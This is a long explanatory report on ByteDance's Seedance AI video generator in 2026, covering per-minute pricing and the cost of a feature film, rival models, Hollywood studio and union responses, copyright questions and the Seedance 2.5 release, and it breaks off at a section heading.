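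Rupert Wainwright was at the earliest stage. He met Seedance executives at AI on the Lot and wants to use the model for *Sebastian*, a feature about a Christian saint in third-century Rome. He would shoot part of it on location in Europe and generate the rest, which could reduce the cost of recreating ancient Rome. He compared the technology to the moment when streaming a film to a television "finally became possible".

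### Why they chose Seedance

Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, a senior vice president at JioStar, an Indian joint venture between Disney and Reliance, gave Christopher the most specific explanation for Seedance's rise. He thought it had risen because ByteDance concentrated on pleasing filmmakers and "making things that look filmic". He also credited its better handling of camera directions, lighting and fluid action, which allowed a kind of spectacle that other models did less well. Seedance's large lead in fight scenes on ByteDance's own test is consistent with his explanation.

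ByteDance had also added timeline-based prompting, which lets a filmmaker change a particular moment in a clip. If the lighthouse keeper climbs the stairs well but turns to the window too early, a filmmaker using an ordinary prompt might have to regenerate the whole clip and hope the climb comes out as well the second time. With a timeline, the filmmaker can ask for the turn at the tenth second. This is a more familiar way to work for people used to directing actors, and it should waste fewer good attempts.

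Amit Jain, chief executive of Luma, which sells a competing product, accepted that Seedance was popular but thought its prospects at the big studios were severely limited. He expected them to use Chinese models for early concept work at most, because of the political and copyright risks. Independent filmmakers have fewer such worries, but ByteDance cannot count on keeping them. "We're not loyal," Zada said. "Whatever is the best, we're going to use it."

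## What Seedance costs a filmmaker, and what rivals charge

In July 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that Seedance cost $9 per minute of generated video and Google's Veo cost $24. The paper was probably comparing Seedance at 720p with Veo at 1080p, and at 1080p the two cost nearly the same. By late October several rivals matched Seedance in blind votes and charged far less. For a feature film, though, the number of attempts matters more than the price per minute.

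### Why the published prices differ

ByteDance bills businesses by the token, a unit of video data. Pika's *Seedance 2.5*, a price page from a company that resells the model, gives the formula:

tokens = width × height × frames per second × seconds ÷ 1,024

A minute of video at 24 frames a second uses 1,296,000 tokens at 720p and 2,916,000 at 1080p. In March, ByteDance's list price in China for Seedance 2.0 was 46 yuan ($6.40) per million tokens, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026). Segmind, a reseller, charges $7.37 per million tokens, according to its *Seedance 2.0 Pricing*. At these rates, a 720p minute costs between about $8 and $9.55, a range that includes the $9 in the Miami Herald's copy of the Los Angeles Times article.

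The newspaper took both prices from the ranking site Artificial Analysis. But the site's *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* lists prices per minute of 1080p video, and in June it listed Veo at $24 and had no price for Seedance 2.0. By late October the site's *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* listed Seedance 2.0 at $22.45, only 6 percent less than Veo. So the big saving reported in July was available only to filmmakers who could accept 720p.

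The higher figures from the spring and summer fit too. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported that Higgsfield, which produced *Hell Grind*, was charging $0.30 a second for 720p in the spring. That is $18 a minute, about twice the list price. The director Jason Zada estimated $5 for 15 seconds of "high-definition" video, or $20 a minute. "High-definition" can mean 720p or 1080p, and his figure falls between Higgsfield's price for 720p and ByteDance's for 1080p.

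ByteDance also sells cheaper, faster versions. 王 reports in *字节Seedance 2.0Mini版定价腰斩 视频生成打响B端价格战* that Seedance 2.0 Mini, announced in June, costs about 0.5 yuan a second, half the standard price. CometAPI's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing* lists the full Seedance 2.5 at $10.70 per million tokens. 葉 (2026) reports in *字節跳動開放平價影片模型 API 生成成本大砍逾三成* that ByteDance added 2.5 Flash in November at $7 per million tokens, and that it is nearly twice as fast but is limited to 720p.

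| Version | Resolution | Seller or source of the price | Per generated minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 Mini | 720p | Volcano Engine, June | About $4 |
| 2.0 | 720p | Volcano Engine, March | About $8 |
| 2.0 | Probably 720p | Los Angeles Times, July | $9 |
| 2.0 Fast | 720p | Higgsfield, spring | $14.40 |
| 2.0 | 720p | Higgsfield, spring | $18 |
| 2.0 | "High-definition" | Zada, July | $20 |
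| 2.0 | 1080p | Artificial Analysis, October | $22.45 |
| 2.5 Flash | 720p | BytePlus, November | About $9 |
| 2.5 | 720p | BytePlus | $13.87 |
| 2.5 | 1080p | Artificial Analysis, October | $34.12 |

Reference clips add to the bill in a way that is easy to miss. With a video among the inputs, the rate for Seedance 2.5 drops to $6.40 per million tokens, but CometAPI's examples imply that ByteDance then counts the seconds of the input as well as the output. Suppose the filmmaker uses a 15-second shot of the lighthouse keeper as the reference for a new 5-second shot at 720p:

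(15 + 5) × 21,600 tokens × $6.40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $2.76

Without the clip, the new shot would cost $1.16. Video references worked better than stills in ByteDance's own tests, so the extra cost may be worth paying, but trimming the old shot first makes sense.

Pika charges only for successful runs, which presumably means any run that returns a video. A clip with an obvious error, such as a character with three hands, would therefore still cost full price.

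### The cost of 90 minutes

The cost of finished footage depends on two numbers:

cost of a finished minute = price per generated minute × minutes generated per minute kept

If a filmmaker generates ten minutes of footage for each minute kept, a 90-minute film needs 900 generated minutes. That ratio is only an assumption. The first 25 minutes of *Hell Grind* took 67 hours of generated footage, or roughly 162 minutes for each minute kept.

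| Price per generated minute | At 10 to 1 (assumed) | At 162 to 1 (*Hell Grind*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $9 (Seedance, July) | $8,100 | $131,000 |
| $20 (Zada's estimate) | $18,000 | $292,000 |
| $24 (Veo) | $21,600 | $350,000 |

(The last figure assumes that Veo would need as many attempts as *Hell Grind* did.)

The right-hand column is much closer to the roughly $400,000 that Higgsfield says it spent on computing, out of a total of just under $500,000. If the ratio held throughout, about $2,500 of that computing money paid for footage that appears in the film, and the rest paid for attempts the team threw away.

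That leaves $100,000 for people, editing, sound and everything else. Even if all of it went to the team of 15, each person would get less than $7,000. The published figures don't show how Higgsfield split that money or whether the $500,000 total includes its own staff's salaries, so an outsider might have to pay more.

It's also possible that nobody paid the computing figure. No Film School understood the budget to reflect what the generations cost, "or would cost", on Higgsfield's own platform.

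### Paying for attempts

Higgsfield later published the film's production files, which the Chinese site 钛媒体 (TMTPost) described in August. They record 115,446 generations, nearly twice as many as the first 25 minutes would suggest, but some of these were probably still images. 钛媒体's *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？* counted about 10,000 images and 16,000 clips for the opening. At that ratio, the whole film would have taken about 71,000 clips.

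The files also suggest that experience saves a lot of money. Big action scenes in the middle of the film took 4,000 to 5,000 generations each, while some late scenes by the same team took fewer than about 20. The late scenes may have been simpler, but the team attributed the drop to having worked out its method only near the end. Each character had three reference pictures, which the team approved only if the character stayed recognisable in ten test generations. For each scene, someone wrote a description of the floor plan, landmarks and camera positions and pasted it into every prompt.

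A minute of Seedance 2.5 video costs about $6 at 480p and $34 at 1080p, so filmmakers can save money by experimenting at low resolution and paying for high resolution once. But an employee of a Hangzhou animation company told 钛媒体 that a good draft did not guarantee a good final shot, because the same prompt could give a noticeably different result at a higher resolution. After half a year of work on a feature for cinemas, her company had about 20 minutes of it. The company lowered its target from 4K to 1080p and gave employees computing quotas, and wasting too much counted against them in performance reviews. Some employees went back to Seedance 2.0 because they could predict what it would do.

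Computing takes a smaller share of the budget at some companies making short dramas for phones. One founder said in 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* that he limited it to a third of the total, because if he spent more he could not pay his staff and still make a return. His ordinary AI dramas cost 50,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $11,000). Another producer said in 黄 and 樊's *Seedance宇宙，和它的裂痕* (2026) that Seedance 2.0 had cut the cost of a drama from nearly 200,000 yuan to 50,000, most of which now goes on the model. Viewers accept more flaws in these dramas than they would in a cinema, so neither budget is a reliable guide to the cost of a feature.

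### Sora's exit and the rivals that remained

Sora's daily users had fallen from about 1 million to under 500,000 by the time OpenAI gave up on it in March, and the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. That is at least $2 a day for each user, or $60 a month. OpenAI reportedly moved the computing power to coding and business products. The app closed on 26 April and the API was due to close on 24 September, according to *Dreamina (Seedance) Pricing* (2026) from PriceMyAI, an anonymous price tracker.

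ByteDance doesn't seem to have driven Sora out by charging less. In June, Artificial Analysis still listed ordinary Sora 2 at $6 a minute, less than Seedance, though Sora 2 Pro cost $30 a minute.

At that point Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse shared first place for text-to-video with sound, more than 100 points ahead of Kling and Veo. By late October the field had caught up. These are selected places from Artificial Analysis' ranking for clips that start from an image and include sound:

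| Place | Model | Company | Rating | Price per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | MiniMax H3 (768p) | MiniMax | 1140 | $4.80 |
| 2 | FLUX 3 Max (720p) | Black Forest Labs | 1138 | $2.55 |
| 3 | Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 1138 | $34.12 |
| 4 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Google | 1132 | $9.12 |
| 5 | Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | 1127 | $12.00 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 1121 | $22.45 |
| 10 | HappyHorse-1.1 | Alibaba | 1061 | $10.80 |
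| 13 | Veo 3.1 | Google | 1028 | $24.00 |
| 17 | Kling 3.0 Omni | Kuaishou | 1004 | $8.40 |

The margins of error are about 17 points, so the first seven models are effectively tied. Seedance 2.5 would still beat Veo 3.1 in about 65 percent of pairings. But Google now has a newer model that does about as well as Seedance for roughly a quarter of the price, so the July report that Seedance was better value than its American competitors is out of date. Kling has halved its price since June.

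The Los Angeles Times also named the American startups Runway and Luma as rivals, without giving their prices.

The two cheapest models in the table were entered in the vote at lower resolutions, so their prices may not be for true 1080p. Seedance 2.5 costs $13.87 at 720p, and H3 is still cheaper than that unless it needs nearly three times as many attempts, which it might for some scenes. One director told 钛媒体 that H3 was only about 70 percent as capable as Seedance in complicated story shots, and others still preferred Seedance for realistic people and difficult movement. Voters comparing single clips would not notice most of the extra attempts.

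### The September discounts

ByteDance's sales staff began offering discounts in August and September, 钛媒体 reported on 16 September. A reseller said Seedance 2.0 was available for as little as 55 percent of the list price, and Seedance 2.5 for 88 percent if a company spent nearly a million yuan (about $140,000) a month. Another reseller quoted a retail price for Seedance 2.0 of 0.44 yuan a second, or about $3.70 a minute.

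Earlier in the year, even customers with annual contracts worth 10 million yuan could rarely get a direct discount. ByteDance usually offered at most about 10 percent back in computing vouchers. A person close to the deals told 黄 and 樊 that customers had to supply data in return.

These were mostly private deals in China, and an independent filmmaker in Los Angeles may have benefited little from them. Americans did get some promotions, such as the 24 percent discount on Seedance 2.5 at 1080p that Pika offered in partnership with BytePlus until 16 September.

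One cause was MiniMax's H3, released on 31 July, the same day as Seedance 2.5. MiniMax made the model's weights public, so a company with suitable computers can run it without paying for each clip. A person close to ByteDance estimated that H3 had taken about 20 percent of Seedance's customers, mainly smaller ones making advertisements and animation. But one drama company that spent 150,000 yuan on its own installation found that a polished clip could take nearly two hours, and it kept buying Seedance.

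The other cause was a glut of AI short dramas, the biggest market for these models in China. Companies had used Seedance to make more of them, but viewers did not have more time to watch. Only about 2 percent became hits, and by September some producers were laying people off. Meanwhile, Seedance 2.5 had launched and cost about 50 percent more than 2.0. A difference of a few tenths of a yuan per second had not mattered much while the market was growing, but now it could decide which model a producer used.

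### Why ByteDance could charge so little

Reported profit margins suggest that ByteDance was making money on Seedance in July, though the price of $9 a minute was low enough for people to wonder whether it was taking a loss. 钛媒体 repeated two other Chinese outlets' estimates of Seedance's gross margin, 70 percent and 90 percent. If the 70 percent figure is right, a minute sold for $9 costs ByteDance about $2.70 to generate, and ByteDance would still profit from a customer paying 55 percent of the list price.

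Neither estimate comes from published accounts, and reports about Seedance's finances have been unreliable. Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, said every circulating figure for its revenue was too high, according to 钛媒体's *别再管豆包收费了，Seedance正在疯狂吸金*. A gross margin also normally excludes the cost of research and model training.

Efficient generation would help explain high margins. The first Seedance model already used heavy compression and fewer denoising steps. People close to the team told 黄 and 樊 that version 2.0 has 296 billion parameters but activates only some of them for each clip. Partial activation makes a large model cheaper to run than its size suggests, though not necessarily cheaper than a small one.

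ByteDance's scale probably matters more for research costs. It can have many researchers try different approaches at once and spread the cost across its own apps, cloud customers and resellers. But its computing power is still limited. After the full release in China, users of its Jimeng app waited eight to ten hours for a video. *涨价与降价并存* (程, 2026) reported that ByteDance raised prices there several times, and that one creator calculated the price of a 15-second clip had risen from 0.65 yuan to as much as 5.03 yuan, including a fee to skip the queue. ByteDance probably would not have raised prices this way if it were trying to win customers at any cost.

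The best evidence of selling at a loss comes from introductory offers. From 21 October, new American subscribers to Dreamina could pay $0.29 for their first month instead of $15. Dreamina's *Seedance 2.0 Pricing* puts this at $0.0031 a second for the standard model at 720p, or about 19 cents a minute. Even if ByteDance made a 90 percent margin on the $9 price, that minute would cost it 90 cents to generate. The offer covers only about a minute and a half of video, though, and at the renewal price the same footage costs roughly $9.60 a minute, about the same as through the API.

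A manager at Coze, ByteDance's platform for building AI agents, told TMTPost (钛媒体) that selling only the basic model earned nothing and could lose money. The manager was describing Coze's own business, which sells several kinds of model, so the remark is weak evidence that ByteDance loses money on Seedance as a whole.

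## Why studios and unions held back while some film workers used Seedance

The major studios held back from Seedance mainly for legal and political reasons, and price was not an obstacle. Several of those reasons also apply to American video generators. The unions negotiated rules on how studios may use such tools but did not win a ban.

### One producer's account

The animation producer Joel Kuwahara told the Los Angeles Times that a lot of studios had not approved Seedance but were letting people use it "with a wink and a nod".

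Kuwahara is the only source for this claim. He did not name a studio or production, or explain how he knew. The Decoder repeated his remark without adding a second source.

It is also unclear what kind of use he meant. He may have meant an artist testing an idea on a personal CapCut account, or an outside effects company using Seedance on a studio's shots without telling the studio. A studio's lawyers would worry much more about generated footage in a finished episode than about an artist's private test.

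Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Duncan McWilliam of Outpost VFX praised Seedance at the Cannes summit, but in 科技日报's account he did not mention using it on a studio's film. Jason Zada's second-hand story about the $2 million quotes suggests some studios were interested, but it comes from the same article as Kuwahara's.

Kuwahara's account is plausible, but "a lot of studios" is his own estimate. Better evidence could come from the Midjourney case. In June a magistrate judge ordered Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. to hand over some data on their use of AI, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The judge rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or privileged. Companies usually keep such material confidential, and it may not mention Seedance.

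### If the training claim succeeds

The studios have stated their objections mostly in letters and lawsuits, so outsiders have to infer why they would keep Seedance out of their own productions. One likely reason is their claim in February that ByteDance copied their films without permission to train it.

If a court agreed, ByteDance would owe damages for that copying. A studio that only used the finished model would not have done the copying, but if a generated shot closely resembled somebody else's film, the studio could be liable for releasing it even if nobody there had noticed, because US copyright law does not require intent. A court order against ByteDance could also cut off access to the tool halfway through a production. And it would be awkward for a studio to accuse ByteDance in court of stealing its films while using the resulting model. Midjourney's request for the studios' AI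 data shows that defendants look for this kind of inconsistency.

Nobody knows whether the training was unlawful. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) described the critical question as whether generative models promote new expression or substitute for the works they learned from. One court has ruled against an AI developer on fair use, in a case between Thomson Reuters and a startup called Ross. Ross had trained a legal research tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The court found strong evidence that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. But Ross's tool competed directly with Westlaw and did not generate new works, so the ruling is a limited guide to video models.

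A studio that waits for legal certainty could wait for years. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month. The same legal doubt applies to any American generator whose maker did not license its training footage. In the meantime, stronger filters reduce the risk of accidental copying. *Hollywood strikes copyright deal with ByteDance over AI tools* (Sunil, 2026) reported that the MPA and ByteDance agreed on such guardrails in August.

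### Who owns a generated shot

A studio also has to worry about whether it can stop others from copying what it generates. According to the main US guidance, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (January 2025), copyright protects AI output only where a human has determined enough of its expressive elements. Writing prompts does not meet that standard, but a person can meet it by creatively arranging or modifying the output, or by including human work that remains perceptible in the result.

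If the filmmaker types a prompt for the lighthouse keeper climbing the stairs, generates 64 clips and keeps the best, they probably have no copyright in that clip. The US Copyright Office does not regard selecting a single output as a creative act, according to Mondaq's *Copyrightability of AI Outputs*. The filmmaker has a stronger claim if they cut many clips together into a story, because they make creative choices about order and timing. In an earlier decision on the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office protected the text and the arrangement but not the AI-generated pictures, according to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026).

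The filmmaker would do better to start from original material. If an artist draws the keeper by hand and uses the drawing as a reference input, copyright covers any human expression that survives in the output, but not what the model added. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) compares this with the protection for a derivative work, such as a film based on a novel. For example, Kavan Cardoza used photographs of himself in a mask and torn jacket, so he probably has a better claim to his "last lost boy" than someone who described the same character in words.

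Two court cases have tested the Office's position:

- **Thaler v. Perlmutter.** The Supreme Court declined to hear this case on 2 March 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) considered it apparently settled after that decision that an AI cannot be an author. This leaves open how much a human author has to contribute.
- **Allen v. Perlmutter.** Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with Midjourney, and it won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. When the Office refused to register it, he sued, comparing the AI to a camera, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. In January 2026 the Office asked the court to uphold the refusal. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the dispute as still open in July.

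Allen's comparison with photography is partly right. Photographers also leave a lot to a machine, but they choose the subject, angle and light, whereas Allen typed requests and got back pictures whose details he had not chosen. By the Office's reasoning, even the 3,000-word prompts behind *Hell Grind* would not be enough for copyright by themselves. The Office left open whether prompts could qualify if they gave users enough control. Seedance's timeline-based prompting gives users more control, though the model still determines most of what appears on screen.

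The lack of copyright in AI-generated material is a smaller problem for a whole film than it sounds. TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office* noted the Office's example of a film with AI-generated effects or background art, which has copyright even though those elements separately do not. A pirate who copied the lighthouse film would still infringe. A competitor could perhaps reuse a generated shot of the sea, but few studios would care.

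Studios would care a great deal about the copyright in a character. Disney can sell Grogu toys for decades because nobody else may draw him without permission. If a model had designed Grogu from a prompt, that control would be much weaker. The doubt about copyright is therefore a good reason not to let any model, Chinese or American, design a main character, though it doesn't justify refusing generated backgrounds.

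### Sending unreleased work to ByteDance

Uploading reference material adds to the security risk of using text alone. To keep a character consistent, a studio would have to upload costume designs, footage and perhaps an actor's voice, possibly years before the film's release. A detailed text prompt can also reveal much of a scene.

Some of the concern is specific to China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. A more ordinary worry is that the files might leak or be used to train a later model. 黄 and 樊 reported that some Chinese customers had to supply data to get discounts. A studio would want a contract that ruled this out.

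The actors' 2026 contract adds a duty to protect digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of real performers. Producers must limit access to people with a legitimate business need and make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised copying, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). These terms do not prohibit uploading a replica to ByteDance. But if the replica leaked, the producer would have to defend the choice of supplier, which might be difficult if the studio's own trade association had recently accused ByteDance of mass infringement.

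However, studios already send unreleased footage to outside effects companies, and any online generator involves sending files to someone. There is also little public evidence of harm. In the newspaper's paraphrase, Amit Jain of Luma, who had a strong commercial reason to mention a leak, spoke only in general terms of "geopolitical and intellectual property risks." A cautious studio could upload nothing sensitive and generate only things like skies and crowds, but it would lose most of the benefit of reference inputs.

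### Politics and the market

Congress had already forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States, and in March two senators told the company to shut down Seedance. A studio that relied on the model would risk losing access to it for reasons unrelated to its films.

A studio that used Seedance might also have to explain itself in Washington. TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reported that, as part of the directors' 2026 contract, the studios agreed to send their top executives there to lobby for a federal film tax credit. An executive whose company was generating scenes with a Chinese model would have a harder time asking for public money to support American film jobs.

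Some commentators were more concerned about cultural influence. Dan Neely, chief executive of the AI company Vermillio, told Axios that the real issue was partly "who sets the default" (*Hollywood's copyright fight meets China's AI boom*). Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026) argued that if film-makers everywhere adopted Chinese tools, Hollywood would lose some of its power to spread American stories and values. That argument is speculative, since a director in Los Angeles can tell the same story with either country's software. The essay also disputed that disregard for copyright is a Chinese problem, noting that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all allowed copyrighted characters when they first released their models.

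Jain thought these risks ruled out ByteDance for a major film. "Can you imagine Disney using the ByteDance model for the next 'Snow White'?" he asked. "No way." He competes with ByteDance and benefits if studios believe him, but he is probably right about Disney. It sent ByteDance the first cease-and-desist letter, and its business depends on owning characters.

The business adviser Peter Csathy took the opposite view, saying that Hollywood "ultimately has no choice but to react to market realities". He said film-makers who use AI regarded Seedance as the most powerful video generator available. Csathy advises on AI, so he stands to gain if studios believe they must adapt.

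Csathy's argument was stronger in July than by the end of October, when Google and others had models that roughly tied with Seedance in blind votes. Market pressure may push studios towards AI video, but no longer towards ByteDance in particular. The forecast in the Los Angeles Times article has media companies' spending on AI rising from $2.6 billion in 2024 to $12.5 billion in 2029, or about 37 percent a year, but any supplier could get that money.

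### The 2026 union contracts

Actors, writers and directors negotiated new four-year contracts in 2026 with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. The contracts regulate what producers do with AI, whichever company made the model.

The actors' contract has the most detailed rules. SAG-AFTRA members approved it with 91.4 percent in favour, Screen Daily reported, and it took effect on 1 July. Under its definition, a generated character is a "Synthetic" only if it meets all of these conditions:

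1. A generative AI system created it.
2. The producer has hired no human performer for the role.
3. It is meant to give the clear impression of being a human performer, and does.
4. It is not recognisable as a particular real performer.
5. No human provides its voice.

A generated Brad Pitt would therefore not be a Synthetic, because people would recognise him. The rules for replicas, which require consent, would cover him instead. A generated stranger voiced by a human actor also falls outside the definition, which could be a significant gap.

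A producer who wants to use a Synthetic in a human role must notify the union and bargain over it. The producer must show that the Synthetic brings "significant additional value" over both a human performer and a digital replica of one. If the producer and the union cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have earned in the role.

SAG-AFTRA had been expected to make a simpler demand, known as the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, that studios pay into a fund what an actor would have earned. The studios refused because they considered the use of synthetic performers still hypothetical, according to two studio sources in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. The contract does not define "significant additional value". SAG-AFTRA's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland argued that this uncertainty is itself a deterrent, and expected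 the process to take about a month. That delay would matter more to a weekly series than to a feature with a flexible schedule. The deterrent would weaken if an arbitrator interpreted the phrase broadly.

The change most relevant to Seedance may be the rule on replicas made without a scan. A producer can now make a convincing copy of an actor from ordinary footage of the film, and the contract confirms that this copy gets the same protection as one made from a body scan. If the producer uses a replica that someone else created, the actor must receive at least the daily minimum, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would have earned them.

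The writers' contract keeps the rules from 2023. According to the guild's magazine, Written By, a company cannot force a writer to use generative AI, must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer, and cannot pay a lower rewrite fee for work on that material. These rules affect screenplays more than video.

Directors got a rule that covers generated scenes. The Directors Guild of America (DGA) sums it up as "footage is footage", meaning that the director is in charge whether a camera or a computer produced the shot. Studios cannot use generative AI in the creative elements of a picture without consulting the director, according to the DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026). They must also disclose planned AI use while negotiating to hire a director. Directors cannot veto that use, so a studio could still choose Seedance over the director's objection.

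All three contracts require notice when a studio licenses covered work to train a commercial AI system, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026). None guarantees workers a share of the money. The AMPTP rejected revenue sharing, arguing that the studios had not yet worked out how to earn reliable income from such licences.

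### The Academy's rules

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, changed its rules on 1 May. For films released in 2026, an acting nomination requires a credited role "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and a screenplay must have a human author. The Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) also lets the Academy ask how a film used AI and how much of the work was human.

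A film with generated footage can still compete for Best Picture. Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, wrote that the Academy had not banned AI and had left voters to judge whether humans led the creative work. The rules give a studio that wants awards much more reason to avoid generated actors than generated scenery.

### A hybrid film with union actors

Zada has said he will employ union actors on *Terrarium*. The lighthouse film shows what that would involve. Suppose the filmmaker signs the SAG-AFTRA agreement and hires an actress to play the keeper. The rules then treat these three shots differently:

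| Shot | SAG-AFTRA contract | Copyright | Acting Oscar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The actress climbs a real staircase, with a generated storm outside the window | Ordinary acting work | Covers the filmed performance, but not the storm alone | Eligible |
| Seedance generates the keeper falling from the gallery, using footage of the actress | Digital replica, with rules on consent, payment and security | Covers human work still visible in the result | The Academy may ask how much she performed |
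| Seedance generates a ferryman, including his voice | Synthetic, with notice and bargaining | Probably none for the clip alone | Ineligible |

The fall is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because uploading a few seconds of existing footage creates a replica, even though it might feel like ordinary effects work. The filmmaker would need the actress's consent unless the change kept to what she had already performed or to a script she had received by the day she shot the scene. She would probably also have to pass ByteDance's face check before Seedance accepted the footage.

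Generating the ferryman might not be worth the trouble. Danger could be a reason to generate a performer, but the union would ask why a replica of a stunt performer would not do, and rowing a boat and saying two lines involves little danger. Hiring an actor only for the voice would avoid the rule, but the filmmaker might as well film the actor too.

Replacing the actors would not save much either. SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026) gives a minimum of $1,560 a week for films in its "moderate low budget" category, plus 22 percent for pensions and health from September. Two actors for four weeks would cost:

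2 × 4 × $1,560 × 1.22 ≈ $15,200

Generating half of a 90-minute film at $9 a minute would cost about $66,000 if it took as many failed attempts as *Hell Grind*. A small production saves money mainly on sets, travel and effects, so it can employ union actors and still save money by using Seedance. However, well-known actors charge far more than the minimum, and residuals would add to the bill.

### What has happened to film jobs

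Film jobs have become scarcer, but there is little evidence of how much AI has contributed. The writers' union, the WGA, said in its 2026 contract summary that an industry contraction had reduced jobs and strained its health fund. It did not attribute the contraction to AI or give a number. The strain had built up over several years, and Seedance became useful to filmmakers only in 2026, so Seedance cannot explain most of it.

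Actors' fears are mostly about the future. Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged that many members were afraid that widespread use of replicas and synthetic performers would severely reduce work for ordinary actors. If the studios were truthful in calling synthetic performers hypothetical, few actors had yet lost jobs on studio productions to them. But that would not count losses that are hard to measure because nobody is formally dismissed, such as a background actor who was never hired because the crowd was computer-generated, or an artist whose concept drawings a model replaced.

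The opposite claim is that cheap generation creates jobs by making more films possible. Jon Erwin, the director of the biblical series *House of David*, said that without AI tools the series might never have gone into production and provided 600 jobs, according to a highly promotional article by 程. The series first appeared in February 2025, before ByteDance had released any version of Seedance, so his example is about AI tools in general. Nobody can verify that the series depended on them, but lower effects costs could plausibly let a project go ahead that still needs hundreds of people on set.

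It is less clear that films made almost entirely with AI would do the same. Cardoza's fantasy series might not exist without Seedance, but he makes it alone. *Hell Grind* had a team of 15, while Erwin said his series employed about 600 people. The effect on jobs therefore depends on whether producers use AI to finish films that also employ a cast and crew, or to replace those workers.

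## August to December 2026: a copyright agreement, a new model and wider use

ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026 and signed an agreement with the MPA on copyright safeguards on 17 August. The agreement addresses the studios' complaint about the model's outputs, but neither side has published terms that settle the complaint about training or provide payment for past use. By November, crew members had described Seedance shots in two Chinese television series, and the American director Jon Erwin had talked about using the model on a film that played in US cinemas.

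### What changed in Seedance 2.5

The new model doubled the maximum length of a clip from 15 to 30 seconds. One example in ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) is a continuous shot of a singer who leaves her dressing room, takes a microphone from a crew member in the corridor and walks out in front of a full arena. Under the old limit, a filmmaker would have had to join two clips to make this shot. The model also accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 sound recordings as references, compared with nine, three and three for Seedance 2.0.

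The filmmaker with the lighthouse keeper could now give the model pictures of her from behind, of her coat wet and dry, and of every landing on the staircase. Seedance 2.5 is also meant to better follow clay renders, which are plain grey 3D models without textures. The filmmaker could build a rough lighthouse in 3D software, move a virtual camera up the stairs and have Seedance turn the result into realistic footage. The 3D scene would set the layout and the camera's path, which are hard to describe in words.

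Prompts can also divide a clip into timed parts. Another of ByteDance's examples, a scene from Peking opera, uses three pictures of performers and one of the stage. For the first five seconds the camera circles the Overlord, until the flags on his back sweep past the lens and block the view. The camera comes out beside Consort Yu and follows her long sleeves until the tenth second, when a warrior somersaults in for a fight. Live-action directors also block the view this way to hide a cut. Here it presumably helps the model move from one reference picture to the next.

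Longer clips can waste more footage, because one mistake spoils a continuous take. ByteDance's raters were satisfied with the motion in 43.88 percent of the Seedance 2.0 clips that started from an image. Suppose each half of a 30-second clip had that chance, independently of the other half:

chance that both halves work = 0.4388 × 0.4388 ≈ 0.19

The filmmaker would then have to generate about 156 seconds for every 30 seconds kept, compared with 68 seconds if they made the two halves separately. The real difference is probably smaller, since Seedance 2.5 should handle motion better than 2.0, and a clip that starts well may be more likely to end well. Seedance 2.5 also lets filmmakers edit the picture or sound at chosen moments, which would reduce the difference further.

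ByteDance also promises that users will be able to extend a video several times, to a length of several minutes, with the same characters and setting. Extension was one of Seedance 2.0's weakest features. Each extension continues from the last, so if a character's coat changes from yellow to orange in the second, it will probably still be orange in the third.

There is little outside evidence of how much the model improved. Seedance 2.5 and 2.0 were effectively tied in Artificial Analysis' blind votes in late October, though people comparing single clips had little chance to notice improvements in how the model used references or made edits. Some employees of the Hangzhou animation company went back to 2.0.

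On 22 September ByteDance added a Draft mode, which makes cheap versions at 480p and then produces the chosen one at 1080p. 程 relayed the company's estimate that this saves 57 percent on a 5-second clip that takes four attempts. The estimate fits the prices of about $6 a minute at 480p and $34 at 1080p:

1 − (4 × 6 + 34) ÷ (4 × 34) ≈ 0.57

With 64 attempts per shot, as on *Hell Grind*, the saving would be about 81 percent. These savings depend on the final clip looking like the draft. The Hangzhou company had found in the summer that it might not, but Draft mode did not exist then.

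### The agreement of 17 August

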